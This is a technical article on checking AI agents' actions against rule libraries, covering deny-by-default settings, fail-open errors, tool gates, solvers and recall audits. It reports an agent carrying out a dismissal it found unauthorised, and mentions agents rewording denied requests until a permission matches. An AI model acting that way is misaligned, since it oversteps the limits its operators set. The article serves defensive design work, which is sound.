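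p × C_violation > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_violation)

If a wrongly blocked refund costs the shop $20 in staff time and goodwill, and a violation costs $5,000, the shop should deny a request when the chance of a violation is greater than 20/5,020, or about 1 in 250.

The probability p must be the violation rate among requests with a no-match result, which can differ from the 2% rate across all the shop's requests. With 90% recall and independent misses, 982 requests have no match and only two of them are violations, so p is 0.2%. Allowing them is cheaper, because the two violations cost $10,000 while 980 wrong rejections would cost $19,600. If the search always misses permissions and prohibitions together, 20 of 1,000 no-match requests are violations, so p is 2% and denying is much cheaper.

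The same rule applies to requests for which the search found a permission. In the earlier example with 70% recall, 0.6% of the checker's passes were wrong, which is above the 0.4% threshold. At these costs, the shop would lose less by rejecting every refund than by trusting the checker's passes. Automatic approval would be cheaper only if recall exceeded about 80%. No shop would reject every refund, but the calculation shows that changing the no-match default can't make up for a search that misses too many prohibitions.

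Referral is often cheaper than either default. If a review costs $4 and the reviewer always decides correctly, reviewing all 982 no-match requests costs $3,928. The shop should refer a request if the review costs less than both p × C_violation and (1 − p) × C_block. At these prices, this holds for every p between 0.08% and 80%.

Having the judge read the whole library may cost even less. The shop's library fits in a prompt, and only about a tenth of requests would need this second check. If the judge made no mistakes, it would approve the 980 legitimate requests and reject the two violations. The other 18 violations would still pass because the search found a permission for them, so they would not get a second check.

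### Objections to default deny

The most obvious objection to a stricter default is that it blocks legitimate work, and the 980 wrong rejections show how large that problem can be. A trial run can measure it in advance. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes an AWS service that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against Cedar policies before allowing it. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to start in a log-only mode, which evaluates requests without blocking them, to avoid unintended denials. Customers can also set a single policy to log-only while the others stay in force. The shop could use log-only mode to count how many legitimate refunds a stricter default would stop.

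An agent may also respond to a denial differently than a customer would. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, denies a tool call if no permission matches and gives the agent an explanation. The explanation can prompt the agent to ask the customer for a missing detail, but it could also lead an agent that keeps trying to finish the task to reword its request until some permission matches.

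Referral avoids many wrong rejections but can tire reviewers, who may start approving everything after approving hundreds of harmless refunds. In the example with independent misses, a reviewer would see one violation in about 490 cases. At $4 a review, referral costs less than allowing the requests only if the reviewer catches at least 40% of the violations. Referral also requires extra software. In *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, Cerbos describes a refund rule that attaches a note requiring a manager's approval above a limit of 500. The note doesn't change the decision, so a denied request stays denied. The shop's own software has to hold the refund, ask the manager and submit a new request.

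People may also get around default deny by adding a very broad permission. If the shop's staff are tired of blocked requests, someone might write "agents may take any step needed to resolve a complaint". Almost every request then has a permission, so the library works as if the default were allow. Retrieval makes this worse, because a vague rule about resolving complaints resembles many requests and will often be retrieved.

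Broad permissions can also grow without anybody editing them. In PERMIS, a rule that lists no actions permits every action defined for its target. If an administrator later defines "delete" as an action for web pages, everyone covered by such a rule can delete them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a partial safeguard. When a customer writes a policy in plain English, automated reasoning checks whether the resulting policy is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

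The most basic objection is that denying isn't always safe. Massacci (2019), in *Is "Deny Access" a Valid "Fail-Safe Default" Principle for Building Security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that people use computers to get information. Someone who is denied a document is no worse off than before. But computers now also control machines, and refusing to let a person take control can be dangerous. Massacci's main example is the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max, in which the pilots struggled to override software acting on faulty sensor data.

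Software agents can face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a bank customer asks an agent to freeze a lost card and the checker finds no matching rule. If the checker denies the request, a thief could keep using the card. If wrongly refusing a freeze costs $5,000 and wrongly allowing one costs $20, the threshold becomes 5,000/5,020, or 99.6%, and the checker should deny the freeze only if the probability of a violation is higher than that. A bank might therefore deny unmatched actions by default when they move money out, but allow them when they only stop money from moving.

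Low stakes can also justify allowing by default. The blog The Universe of Discourse describes a website that streamed films to cable subscribers but had to check subscriptions against an old, overloaded system. The blog's author called this a rare case where a login system should let people in when it can't check. Doing so may give somebody a free film, but it avoids annoying paying customers by wrongly refusing them.

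### Errors and timeouts

A checker also needs a setting for errors, such as a database that is down or a call that takes too long. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it blocks requests when something breaks, and fail-open if it lets them through. In several current systems, this setting differs from the no-match default.

Cedar denies a request if no permission matches, but it ignores any policy that causes an error. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist". Ignoring a permission is fail-closed, but ignoring a prohibition is fail-open, because the system has lost the rule that would have blocked the request.

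The blog One Cloud Please gives an example with one policy that permits everything and another that forbids access unless the request comes through the administrators' network. The field that records the network is optional. If the second policy reads the field without first checking that it exists, a request that omits the field causes an error, and Cedar skips the prohibition and allows the request. The blog's suggested fixes are to always supply the field, test for it in the policy, or override an approval if the response lists any errors. Cedar's validator also detects this mistake before the policy goes into use, if the customer has described which fields exist. It can also detect a misspelled type such as "Uzer", which would stop a policy from ever matching.

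Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers, can send each proposed change to outside checkers, called admission webhooks, before accepting it. Each webhook has a list of the kinds of change it checks. If a change matches no webhook's list, no webhook can block it. If a change matches but the call to the webhook fails or takes too long (by default, more than ten seconds), Kubernetes rejects the change unless an administrator has chosen to ignore such failures. An administrator who sees these rejections during an outage might conclude that the system is strict, even though it would let through a change that no list covers.

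Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a chatbot's answer into logic and compare it with a formal policy. They return one result for text they can't translate into the policy's terms and another for text too complex to process. The calling application decides what to do in each case.

| System | No rule matches | A rule or call fails |
|---|---|---|
| ACAL, deny-biased enforcement point | Block | Block |
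| ACAL, permit-biased enforcement point | Allow | Allow |
| Cedar | Block | Ignore the failed policy and decide on the rest |
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Allow | Block, unless set to ignore failures |
| Automated Reasoning checks | The application decides | The application decides |

In a checker that searches for its rules, an error can easily look like a no-match result. If the search service times out and the software replaces the missing answer with an empty list, the checker applies its no-match default. If that default is to allow, every request would pass until someone repaired the service.

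A partial failure is harder to catch. Suppose the shop keeps its refund rules and its finance rules in separate indexes, and the finance index is down. If the software continues with partial results, the checker gets Rule P from the refund index but not Rule D from the finance index. Because the list isn't empty, the no-match default doesn't apply, and the checker approves the jacket refund. To prevent this, the search has to report which indexes responded, and the checker has to treat a missing response as an error even when the other index returns a rule that permits the refund.

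## Checking every rule instead of searching for some

Defaults and error settings only limit the damage after a search has missed a rule. A checker can also drop the ranked search, so that no rule is missed because it ranked sixth. The shop could test the scope condition of all 400 rules in code, attach its rules to the agent's tools in advance, ask a language model about each rule separately, or put the whole library in one prompt. It could also use a solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical formulas, to prove that every possible refund falls under at least one rule.

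### Testing every scope condition

If a system loads every policy, as ACAL allows, it tests each policy's target exactly. Suppose the target of Rule D, which forbids paying a card that the customer didn't use for the purchase, is "the action is a payment". The jacket refund meets that condition whether the customer writes "card", "instrument" or "Sam's Visa". A computer can test 400 such conditions in well under a second, so the shop would gain almost nothing by searching first.

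ACAL's other option, a database query, is fairly safe in the form OASIS describes. The query fetches the policies for all the requests the system is expected to handle, rather than for one request at a time. The shop's refund service could run such a query once at startup, and someone could review the result. The query would still miss Rule D if it selected policies labelled "refund" and the finance team had labelled theirs "payment".

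The main obstacle is writing conditions that a computer can test. For Rule D, comparing two card numbers is enough. A rule against offering compensation unless the customer asks for it is harder to test, because someone has to read the conversation and decide whether the customer asked. A language model can make that decision and record it in a field, but if it decides wrongly, the exact test on that field gives the wrong answer.

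### Attaching rules to tools

An agent has to name a tool to use it, so matching rules by tool name is more dependable than matching them by the wording of a request. AWS's sample policy for John's refunds, for instance, names one refund tool and can match only calls to that tool.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this approach in *Reason Less, Verify More* using "gates", short programs that compare a tool call with the current database before the call takes effect. A gate either allows the call or rejects it with a reason, without using a search or a language model. The tools in their simulated airline carried out any well-formed command, including ones that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

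Adding four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same increase. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 trials, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checks the booking rather than what the user says.

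The researchers also compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed for this booking | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate ran every time it should have, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were part of the correct solution. Attaching a rule to a tool ensures that the rule runs, but not that it is coded correctly. The researchers also removed gates one at a time from a five-gate version, and success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

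Four gates also enforce only four rules. A gate can't decide a question that takes judgement, and if one of these gates crashed, the call went through. GPT-4o mini still failed 58% of the time. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gates may work less well on new ones. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, so stronger models may still benefit, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

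### Linking hundreds of rules automatically

Writing 400 gates by hand would take a long time. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, had a language model do most of the work for agents that use websites:

1. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from documents and turns them into logical rules about yes-or-no facts.
2. It splits vague or compound rules into simpler ones and merges duplicates, and repeats this until nothing changes or the budget runs out.
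3. The system groups related rules, then joins all the groups that involve a particular action, such as deleting data, into a "circuit" for that action.
4. When the agent is about to act, the system identifies the action, fetches its circuit, establishes each fact and tests each rule.

The final decision depends on weights that the system learns from labelled examples. Consider rules of the form "if the agent does this, that must be true". Doing nothing breaks none of them. If acting breaks one rule with weight θ, the formula makes acting e^(−θ) times as probable as not acting, so the difference between the two probabilities is

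P(act) − P(don't act) = (e^(−θ) − 1) / (e^(−θ) + 1)

The system blocks the action if this difference is below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of −0.1, it blocks an action that breaks a rule of weight 2, which gives −0.76, but not one that breaks a rule of weight 0.1, which gives −0.05. Chen, Kang and Li chose soft weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. If Rule D's weight were too low, the shop's system could let through a refund that breaks it, even after finding the rule and evaluating it correctly.

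The researchers tested four methods on about 3,100 records of web agents. In many of the records, they had attacked the agent to make it break a particular policy. All four methods received the same policies. The table shows results for three of the methods, with ranges across two kinds of attack.

| Method | Violated rules identified | False alarms | Model calls per record | Seconds per record |
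|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in one prompt | 31.5% | 7–8% | 1 | 6–7 |
| One call per rule | 69–75% | 15–18% | 27–32 | 75–80 |
| ShieldAgent's circuits | 87.5–92.7% | 4–6% | 10–11 | 31–34 |

Checking every rule separately leaves no rule out, but the circuits still did better, so the improvement must come from better judging. For example, it could come from breaking rules into simple facts and using special tools to establish them. The first two rows use GPT-4o, which is now old, so a current model would probably do better.

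ShieldAgent still failed to identify 7% to 13% of the violated rules. The published results don't show how many of these were missing from the circuit and how many the system judged wrongly. In a live test, the system gave agents feedback at each step. Averaged over six websites, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64%, so more than a third still broke a rule.

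Some rules apply to more than one tool. RIMRULE, a system by Gao and colleagues, stores tips for using tools. Its filter always keeps tips on breaking a task into steps, and keeps other tips only if they concern a tool, or a category of tool, that is available to the agent. Filtering by the available tools is safer than filtering by the tool the agent has chosen, because a rule isn't missed when the agent chooses the wrong tool. But RIMRULE then ranks the remaining tips and keeps only the top k, so even a tip that always passes the filter can be cut. That is acceptable for tips, but the shop needs to check every rule, so it would have to leave out the ranking.

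Suppose 25 of the shop's rules, including Rule D, apply to every payment or every action, and another 40 concern refunds. The judge would then read 65 rules, or about 6,000 tokens, for each refund.

### One question per rule

A checker can also ask a language model about each rule in turn. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, did this at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each of 11 real applications for company loans against 36 rules, making 396 checks in total. It marked 290 of them compliant, 41 as policy exceptions (deviations that the bank may allow but has to document), 38 non-compliant and 25 as missing information. It referred the other two to a person.

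The bank already knew of 13 exceptions in these applications, and the checker flagged 11. In one of the two it missed, Claude recognised the exception but marked the rule compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application listed covenants (conditions that a borrower has to meet) from an earlier loan. Claude couldn't tell whether they applied to the new loan, and didn't flag that the new loan had none. Claude was given the relevant rule both times, so better retrieval wouldn't have helped.

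The checker also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral and an empty section on environmental risk. It raised false alarms too, but their rate is unknown because Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert. The number of violations that both the checker and the bank missed is also unknown.

The list of verdicts has a weakness that ACAL avoids. "Compliant" also covers rules that don't apply, for example because the company is below a size limit. If Claude misreads the company's size and wrongly decides a rule doesn't apply, the output looks the same as if the application had met it.

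With 400 rules, each refund costs considerably more to check. Suppose the instructions and refund record take up 1,000 tokens and each rule about 92. Checking the rules separately means reading about 437,000 tokens per refund, compared with 38,000 if the judge reads the whole library once. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, separate checks cost 44 cents per refund, or about $4,400 for 10,000 refunds, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a single violation in the earlier example. At the speed of the one-call-per-rule method in the ShieldAgent test, 400 calls in a row would take 17 to 19 minutes, but the shop could run them at the same time.

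False alarms are a bigger problem than money. If each check has a probability f of wrongly reporting a violation, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm across 400 rules is

1 − (1 − f)^400

In the ShieldAgent test, 15% to 18% of records had false alarms over roughly 30 checks each, which implies an f of about 0.5% to 0.7%. At that rate, the shop would wrongly flag between 87% and 95% of its legitimate refunds. The real figure should be lower, because a model is unlikely to flag a refund for breaking a rule about staff holidays. But to flag only 1% of legitimate refunds, the shop would need no more than one false alarm in about 40,000 checks.

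The shop could reduce both problems by first asking only which rules apply, in batches of 20, and then having the judge examine only the rules returned. The first step takes 20 calls and about 57,000 tokens. It can still miss a rule, but unlike a top-k search, it considers whether each rule applies and can return any number of them.

### The whole library in one prompt

Having the model read everything at once takes much less compute than asking it 400 questions, but it may overlook a rule even though the rule is in the prompt.

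Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, measured how often this happens. Each of their 96 questions tells a story and asks for a decision that depends on five rules. The prompt includes those five in a pool of 200 rules, so the model doesn't have to search outside it. The model has to answer and cite the rules it used. The rules average 71 words, so the pool is about 14,000 words long, well within the length at which Eliav's models could still pick out facts.

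The 11 models cited 48% to 73% of the needed rules when all five came from the same kind of text, such as contracts, and 40% to 63% when the five came from a mixture of contracts, government reports, how-to guides and books. Only about 28% of all answers cited all five rules, and about two-thirds of those answers applied at least one cited rule wrongly.

The researchers also varied the size of the pool for three models, which helps show how much irrelevant rules interfere with relevant ones. When MiniMax-M2.7 received only the five needed rules, it cited 84.8% of them. With 200 rules in the prompt, it cited 58.5% of the needed ones. For this model, searching first would be better only if the search found more than about 69% of the needed rules (58.5 divided by 84.8). The true break-even point is somewhat higher, because the search would also return irrelevant rules. At the 70% recall assumed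 earlier for the shop, the two designs would perform about equally.

These results probably understate how well the models would do for a shop. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could and deliberately complicated the rules by adding exceptions, conflicts and extra conditions in five rounds. A model might also use a rule without citing it.

*HANDBOOK.md* tested agents with reasoning on and with more realistic rules. Each of its 65 office tasks includes a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent has to open the handbook file, but the file tool returns the text without truncating it. To pass, the agent must meet all of about 13 criteria, some of which check that it did not do something forbidden. As of July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading configurations passed less than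 25%.

An agent with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would also pass about 36% of trials, so these agents did most of the work correctly. In the June results, allowing one failed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, but the failed criterion was often an important control, such as a required approval.

Two failures show what happened after agents had found the rule:

- A handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial that the researchers examined. In one trial, it looked for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.
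- Another handbook required a manager's approval for expenses over $5,000. The junior analyst who had spent $7,500 had approved the expense himself. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this and looked up five user profiles, then mistook the analyst's account for the financial controller's and cleared the expense.

The researchers recommend enforcing strict controls outside the model, and cite gates like those of Reddy and colleagues as one way to do this. The shop could use a gate for Rule D, which only requires comparing two card numbers, and leave the rules that need judgement to a model.

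### Proving that no request falls through

A solver can show whether the library has gaps before any customer makes a request. Suppose refunds depend on two attributes: the number of days since purchase, from 0 to 365, and the destination, which is either the original card or another one. The library has two rules:

- Rule 1 permits the refund if the destination is the original card and at most 60 days have passed.
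- Rule 2 forbids the refund if the destination is another card.

A request that no rule matches must make both scope conditions false:

not (destination = original and days ≤ 60) and not (destination = other)

The second half leaves only the original card. The first half then requires more than 60 days, so the solver returns an example such as a refund to the original card after 61 days. The shop now adds Rule 3, which forbids refunds to the original card after more than 60 days. This adds another part to the formula:

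and not (destination = original and days > 60)

The number of days would now have to be both more than 60 and not more than 60. No request can satisfy the formula, which proves that every request matches at least one rule. The shop could have tried all 732 combinations, but a solver can also handle attributes such as names and amounts, which have too many possible values to try.

Once the shop has this proof, it knows that every refund has a rule that covers it. If a refund gets a no-match result, either the search missed a rule or the checker lacked a fact, so the checker can treat the result as an error.

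*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how the analysis tools for Cedar, the policy language from AWS, use a solver to check policies. One example policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. To check whether the policy denies every request, the system translates it into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. The solver finds a solution, which the system turns into a counterexample in which Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". The raw solution also contained a course category that was its own parent, which is impossible, so the system must repair such errors before presenting a counterexample.

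AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains two guarantees, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that any property the tool confirms holds for every possible request. Completeness means that if the tool reports a problem, at least one real request causes it. Torlak proved both for five analyses, assuming the solver is correct. These check whether a set of policies allows every request, whether it denies every request, whether one set allows every request that another allows, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request.

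None of these directly tests whether every request matches some rule. But Cedar allows a request only if a permission matches it, so the shop could copy its library, change every prohibition in the copy to a permission, and check whether the copy allows every request. If it doesn't, the counterexample is a request that no rule covers. Cedar's symbolic compiler can also prove that a policy never causes an error, which matters because Cedar ignores policies that do.

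Comparing two versions of a library can reveal a rule that someone lost while editing. In an example from AWS, a developer splits one policy of a photo-sharing app into three. The tool finds that the new version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive because a new ban on viewing private files also applies to their owners. If someone at the shop deleted Rule D by accident, the tool would report that the new library was more permissive.

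The same comparison could test whether attaching rules to tools is safe. The shop would compare the 65 rules it uses for refunds with all 400. If both sets give the same decision for every possible refund, the shop can safely leave out the other 335. A similarity search has no fixed set to compare, because the rules it selects change with the wording of each request.

In Torlak's tests on eight sample applications, a typical question took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. The largest application had only 15 policies, so these times may not hold for a library of 400. The shop would also have to write its rules in Cedar first.

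### Rules lost in translation

These designs are complete only for the rules that someone has encoded and the facts available to the checker. If the payment system shows the partner's card only as "method 4471", testing all 400 rules won't reveal the violation. A wrong label can also hide a violation. If the shop attaches Rule D to its refund tool, and the agent pays the partner with a tool for goodwill payments, the gate never runs. A website agent's actions are even easier to mislabel, since a click on "Confirm" might delete a file or buy a product.

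The loan study shows how much can be lost when a model turns prose into rules. The bank's main guideline has 90 numbered paragraphs. Claude kept a paragraph only if it contained a concrete requirement about the content of a loan application and at least one sample application contained the relevant kind of information. Many of the discarded paragraphs covered matters such as who approves a loan, so Claude was right to drop them. But a requirement for a rare type of loan could also be dropped because no sample included such a loan.

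Voboril ran the extraction five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Claude was consistent, but it may still have missed rules, because a paragraph that it wrongly discards every time causes no disagreement between the runs. The guideline also refers to 38 other documents, which the project left out. This omission was at least visible in the results, because references to documents that the checker couldn't open caused most of the 25 "missing information" verdicts.

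Automated reasoning can't fully check a translation either. Suppose the model that AWS uses to translate plain English into Cedar turned Rule D into a ban on refunds to other people's *gift* cards. The result would be a reasonable policy, and the solver has no formula for the original sentence to compare it with.

A person can make that comparison if the system records where each rule came from. Each of Voboril's rules includes the number of its source paragraph, so the bank can list the paragraphs that produced no rule. A 50-page guideline has at least 54 such paragraphs, few enough for an expert to read them all.

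## Statistical bounds on missed rules

A shop that keeps its search needs to know how many applicable rules the search misses, and people who use a search system judge this badly. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers had almost 40,000 documents in STAIRS, an IBM search system, and insisted on finding at least 75% of those relevant to each question. Two paralegals ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Across 40 questions, they had found on average 20% of the relevant documents.

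The lawyers saw only the documents the search returned, and 79% of those were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that it had missed any. The missed documents used other words. Some reports of an accident called it an "event", a "difficulty" or "the subject of your last letter". For another question, the paralegals searched with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 other words and phrases that led to relevant documents.

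To estimate recall, the researchers had to check documents that the searches had not returned. They drew random samples from groups they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. Relevant documents outside those groups were not counted, so the 20% estimate is a maximum. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

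Embedding search would recognise some of those synonyms today, but a manager who reviews only the rules that the refund checker selected has the same problem as the lawyers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that labels on the selected items can't put a useful limit on how many were missed. In the jacket refund, the five selected rules and their labels are the same whether or not Rule D applies, so any calculation based on them gives the same answer in both cases.

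### Sampling the rules that the search left out

The shop can check a random sample of the unselected rules. Suppose it takes 10,000 past requests and has 400 rules, which gives 4 million request-rule pairs. The search selects 10 rules per request, or 100,000 pairs, and staff confirm that the rule applies in 15,000 of them. Staff then draw 3,000 of the 3.9 million unselected pairs at random and find that the rule applies in none of them.

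A sample can easily contain no misses when misses are rare, so finding none doesn't show that recall is 100%. If a share p of the unselected pairs are misses, a random sample of n pairs contains none with a probability of about (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n random draws contain no misses, the miss rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For the sample of 3,000 pairs here, that upper bound is 0.1%.

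A miss rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but 0.1% of 3.9 million is 3,900 misses. Recall could therefore be as low as

15,000 / (15,000 + 3,900) = 79%

The table shows how many unselected pairs the shop would have to check, without finding a single miss, to support a higher figure.

| Minimum recall, with 95% confidence | Misses this allows | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 3,900 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 1,667 | 7,000 |
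| 95% | 789 | 14,800 |
| 99% | 152 | 77,200 |

Even a search with 99% recall will often fail such a test, because a sample of 14,800 pairs still has a 44% chance of containing at least one miss. One miss raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the shop could no longer claim 95% recall.

The rule of three needs about 3N/m checks to rule out m or more misses among N excluded items. Choosing the pairs more cleverly can reduce that number by at most a constant factor. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that when there are no misses, any valid audit must check a number of excluded items at least proportional to N/m, even if it chooses each item based on the results of earlier checks.

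Legal teams have made this kind of mistake. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in an unread pile to within 2 percentage points. For the shop, 2% of the unselected pairs is 78,000, more than five times the number of correct selections. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of having "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall.

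Smaller samples can also make a search look better. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which 1,000 of 2,000 retrieved documents are relevant, as are 3,000 of 100,000 unretrieved documents, so recall is 25%. An auditor who checks a sample of 100 documents from each group has about a 5% chance of finding no relevant documents in the unretrieved sample, and would then estimate recall at 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search an incentive to sample less.

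The rule of three also assumes that staff draw each pair separately. To save reading, they might instead check one refund request against all 390 unselected rules. Eight requests checked this way give 3,120 pairs, but misses may cluster in a few difficult requests, so the shop should treat the pairs as a sample of eight. If it checks 300 randomly chosen requests in full and finds no misses, it can conclude that fewer than 1% of requests have a missed rule.

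### Sampling more where misses are likely

Misses are probably more common just below the cut-off than at the bottom of the ranking. Stratified sampling means dividing the unselected pairs into groups and sampling more heavily from those likely to contain more misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the shop multiplies each group's size by the share of misses in its sample and adds the results.

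Suppose staff check 2,000 of the 200,000 pairs ranked 11th to 30th and find 10 misses. They also check 1,000 of the other 3.7 million pairs and find none. The estimate is 200,000 × 10 / 2,000, or 1,000 misses, which puts recall at about 94%. If there are no other misses, a simple random sample of 3,000 from all 3.9 million pairs would have had a 46% chance of containing none.

This improves the estimate but not the guarantee. If 1,000 draws from the group of 3.7 million turn up no misses, the group could still contain 11,100, including Rule D if it ranked 150th. To tighten the limit without checking more pairs, the shop has to rule out some pairs by other means. Suppose all the requests are refunds, and a solver has proved that only 65 of the 400 rules can affect a refund. If the ten selected rules are always among those 65, 550,000 unselected pairs remain. Drawing 3,000 of these without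 finding a miss would limit the misses to 550 and put recall at 96% or more.

Researchers who review scientific literature use stratified samples to check the papers they excluded. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded records, including at least two from each of 41 categories. After weighting the categories by size, the researchers estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were wrong (95% confidence interval, 0.7% to 8.4%). That estimate implies about 21 more eligible papers among the records nobody reread, and a recall of 98.6%. The recall figure covers only records the original searches returned, just as an audit of the shop's index would cover only indexed rules.

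The weights matter because the sample deliberately over-represents some groups. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a language model rejected 2,343 records. The researchers checked 150 of them, sampling the less confident rejections more heavily, and found 12 relevant papers. If most of the 12 came from the heavily sampled group, applying the raw rate of 8% to the remaining records would give too high an estimate, about 175 more relevant papers.

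### Comparing two retrievers

Capture-recapture estimates the number of misses without anyone reading the unselected rules. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose keyword search finds 80 applicable rules across a batch of requests, embedding search finds 70, and 56 of these are the same. Embedding search has found 56 of the 80 rules that keyword search found, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the applicable rules, the total is

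80 × 70 / 56 = 100

Together, the two searches found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 rules, so they apparently missed six.

If one search finds 80 applicable rules, another finds 70, and 56 appear in both, the estimated total is 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. This estimate assumes that a rule found by one search is no more likely to be found by the second. In practice, both searches easily find rules that closely resemble the request. Now suppose 30 more rules apply because of a card number that the description leaves out. Neither search can find them, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 130, and the two searches together have found 72% of the applicable rules instead of 94%.

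More searches of the same type may not reveal such blind spots. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions by people and language models. Of the 316 papers that researchers confirmed as eligible, seven appeared in only one set, and in each case that set came from a human workflow. The study couldn't count eligible papers that every workflow had missed, because researchers confirmed eligibility only for papers that at least one workflow had put forward.

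A related method, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the total number of different items from how often each is seen. It adds f1² / (2 × f2) to the number of different items seen, where f1 is the number seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent drew from a document collection 450 times and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. The formula gives a total of about 1,498 documents, which was the true number. The estimator works well when every document has a similar chance of turning up. Running the shop's search 450 times on the jacket request would return the same five rules each time, so the repeated searches would provide no information about Rule D.

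### Choosing k from labelled requests

An audit measures the recall of a search after the shop has chosen k. With conformal risk control, the shop instead decides how large a loss it can accept and uses labelled requests to find a suitable k. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the expected loss on the next request then stays within the chosen limit. For the shop, the method works like this:

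1. Draw n past requests at random and label every rule that applies to each.
2. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as k grows, such as the share of applicable rules that the search misses. If Rule P ranks first and Rule D sixth, the jacket's loss is 1/2 for k from 1 to 5 and 0 for any larger k.
3. Calculate the average loss over the n requests for each k.
4. Choose the smallest k that satisfies the condition below, where α is the highest acceptable expected loss.

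(n / (n + 1)) × observed loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 labelled requests and α = 0.05, the observed loss must be at most (501 × 0.05 − 1) / 500, or 4.8%.

The next request's loss is unknown, so the term 1/(n + 1) counts it as 1, the worst possible loss. The proof requires the 501 requests to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next request is then just as likely as the others to be difficult, so its expected loss equals the average over all 501. Increasing k never increases the loss, so a k that is large enough when the next loss is assumed to be 1 is also large enough for the actual loss.

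The conformal correction matters most when there are few labeled examples. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), with 25 examples and a coverage target of 90%, an uncorrected threshold reached 85% coverage, while the conformal threshold reached 92%. The difference disappeared at about 200 examples.

The correction also sets a minimum number of labels. For α = 0.001, 1/(n + 1) can't exceed 0.001, so the shop needs at least 999 labelled requests, and with exactly 999 it can't allow any misses. If no k satisfies the condition, the method uses the largest k. A shop that sets α = 0.001 with 500 labels therefore sends all 400 rules to the judge.

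The shop might prefer to limit false passes directly, but these could become more common as k grows if the extra rules make the judge less accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. They fix this by replacing the loss at each k with the largest loss at that k or any larger one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the loss doesn't have to fall steadily as long as the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding one labelled example hardly changes the result.

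### Conformal filters for language models

Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, applied a simpler conformal method to retrieved text before a language model read it. They labelled snippets as relevant or irrelevant, then set a score threshold to keep a chosen share of the relevant ones. The share kept met every target they tested on two document collections. With a 90% target, the filter based on embeddings removed 35% of the text from one collection. Keeping the top 30 snippets for each query removed slightly less text, 30%, but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. The threshold has an advantage over keeping a fixed number of snippets because the number it keeps can vary by query.

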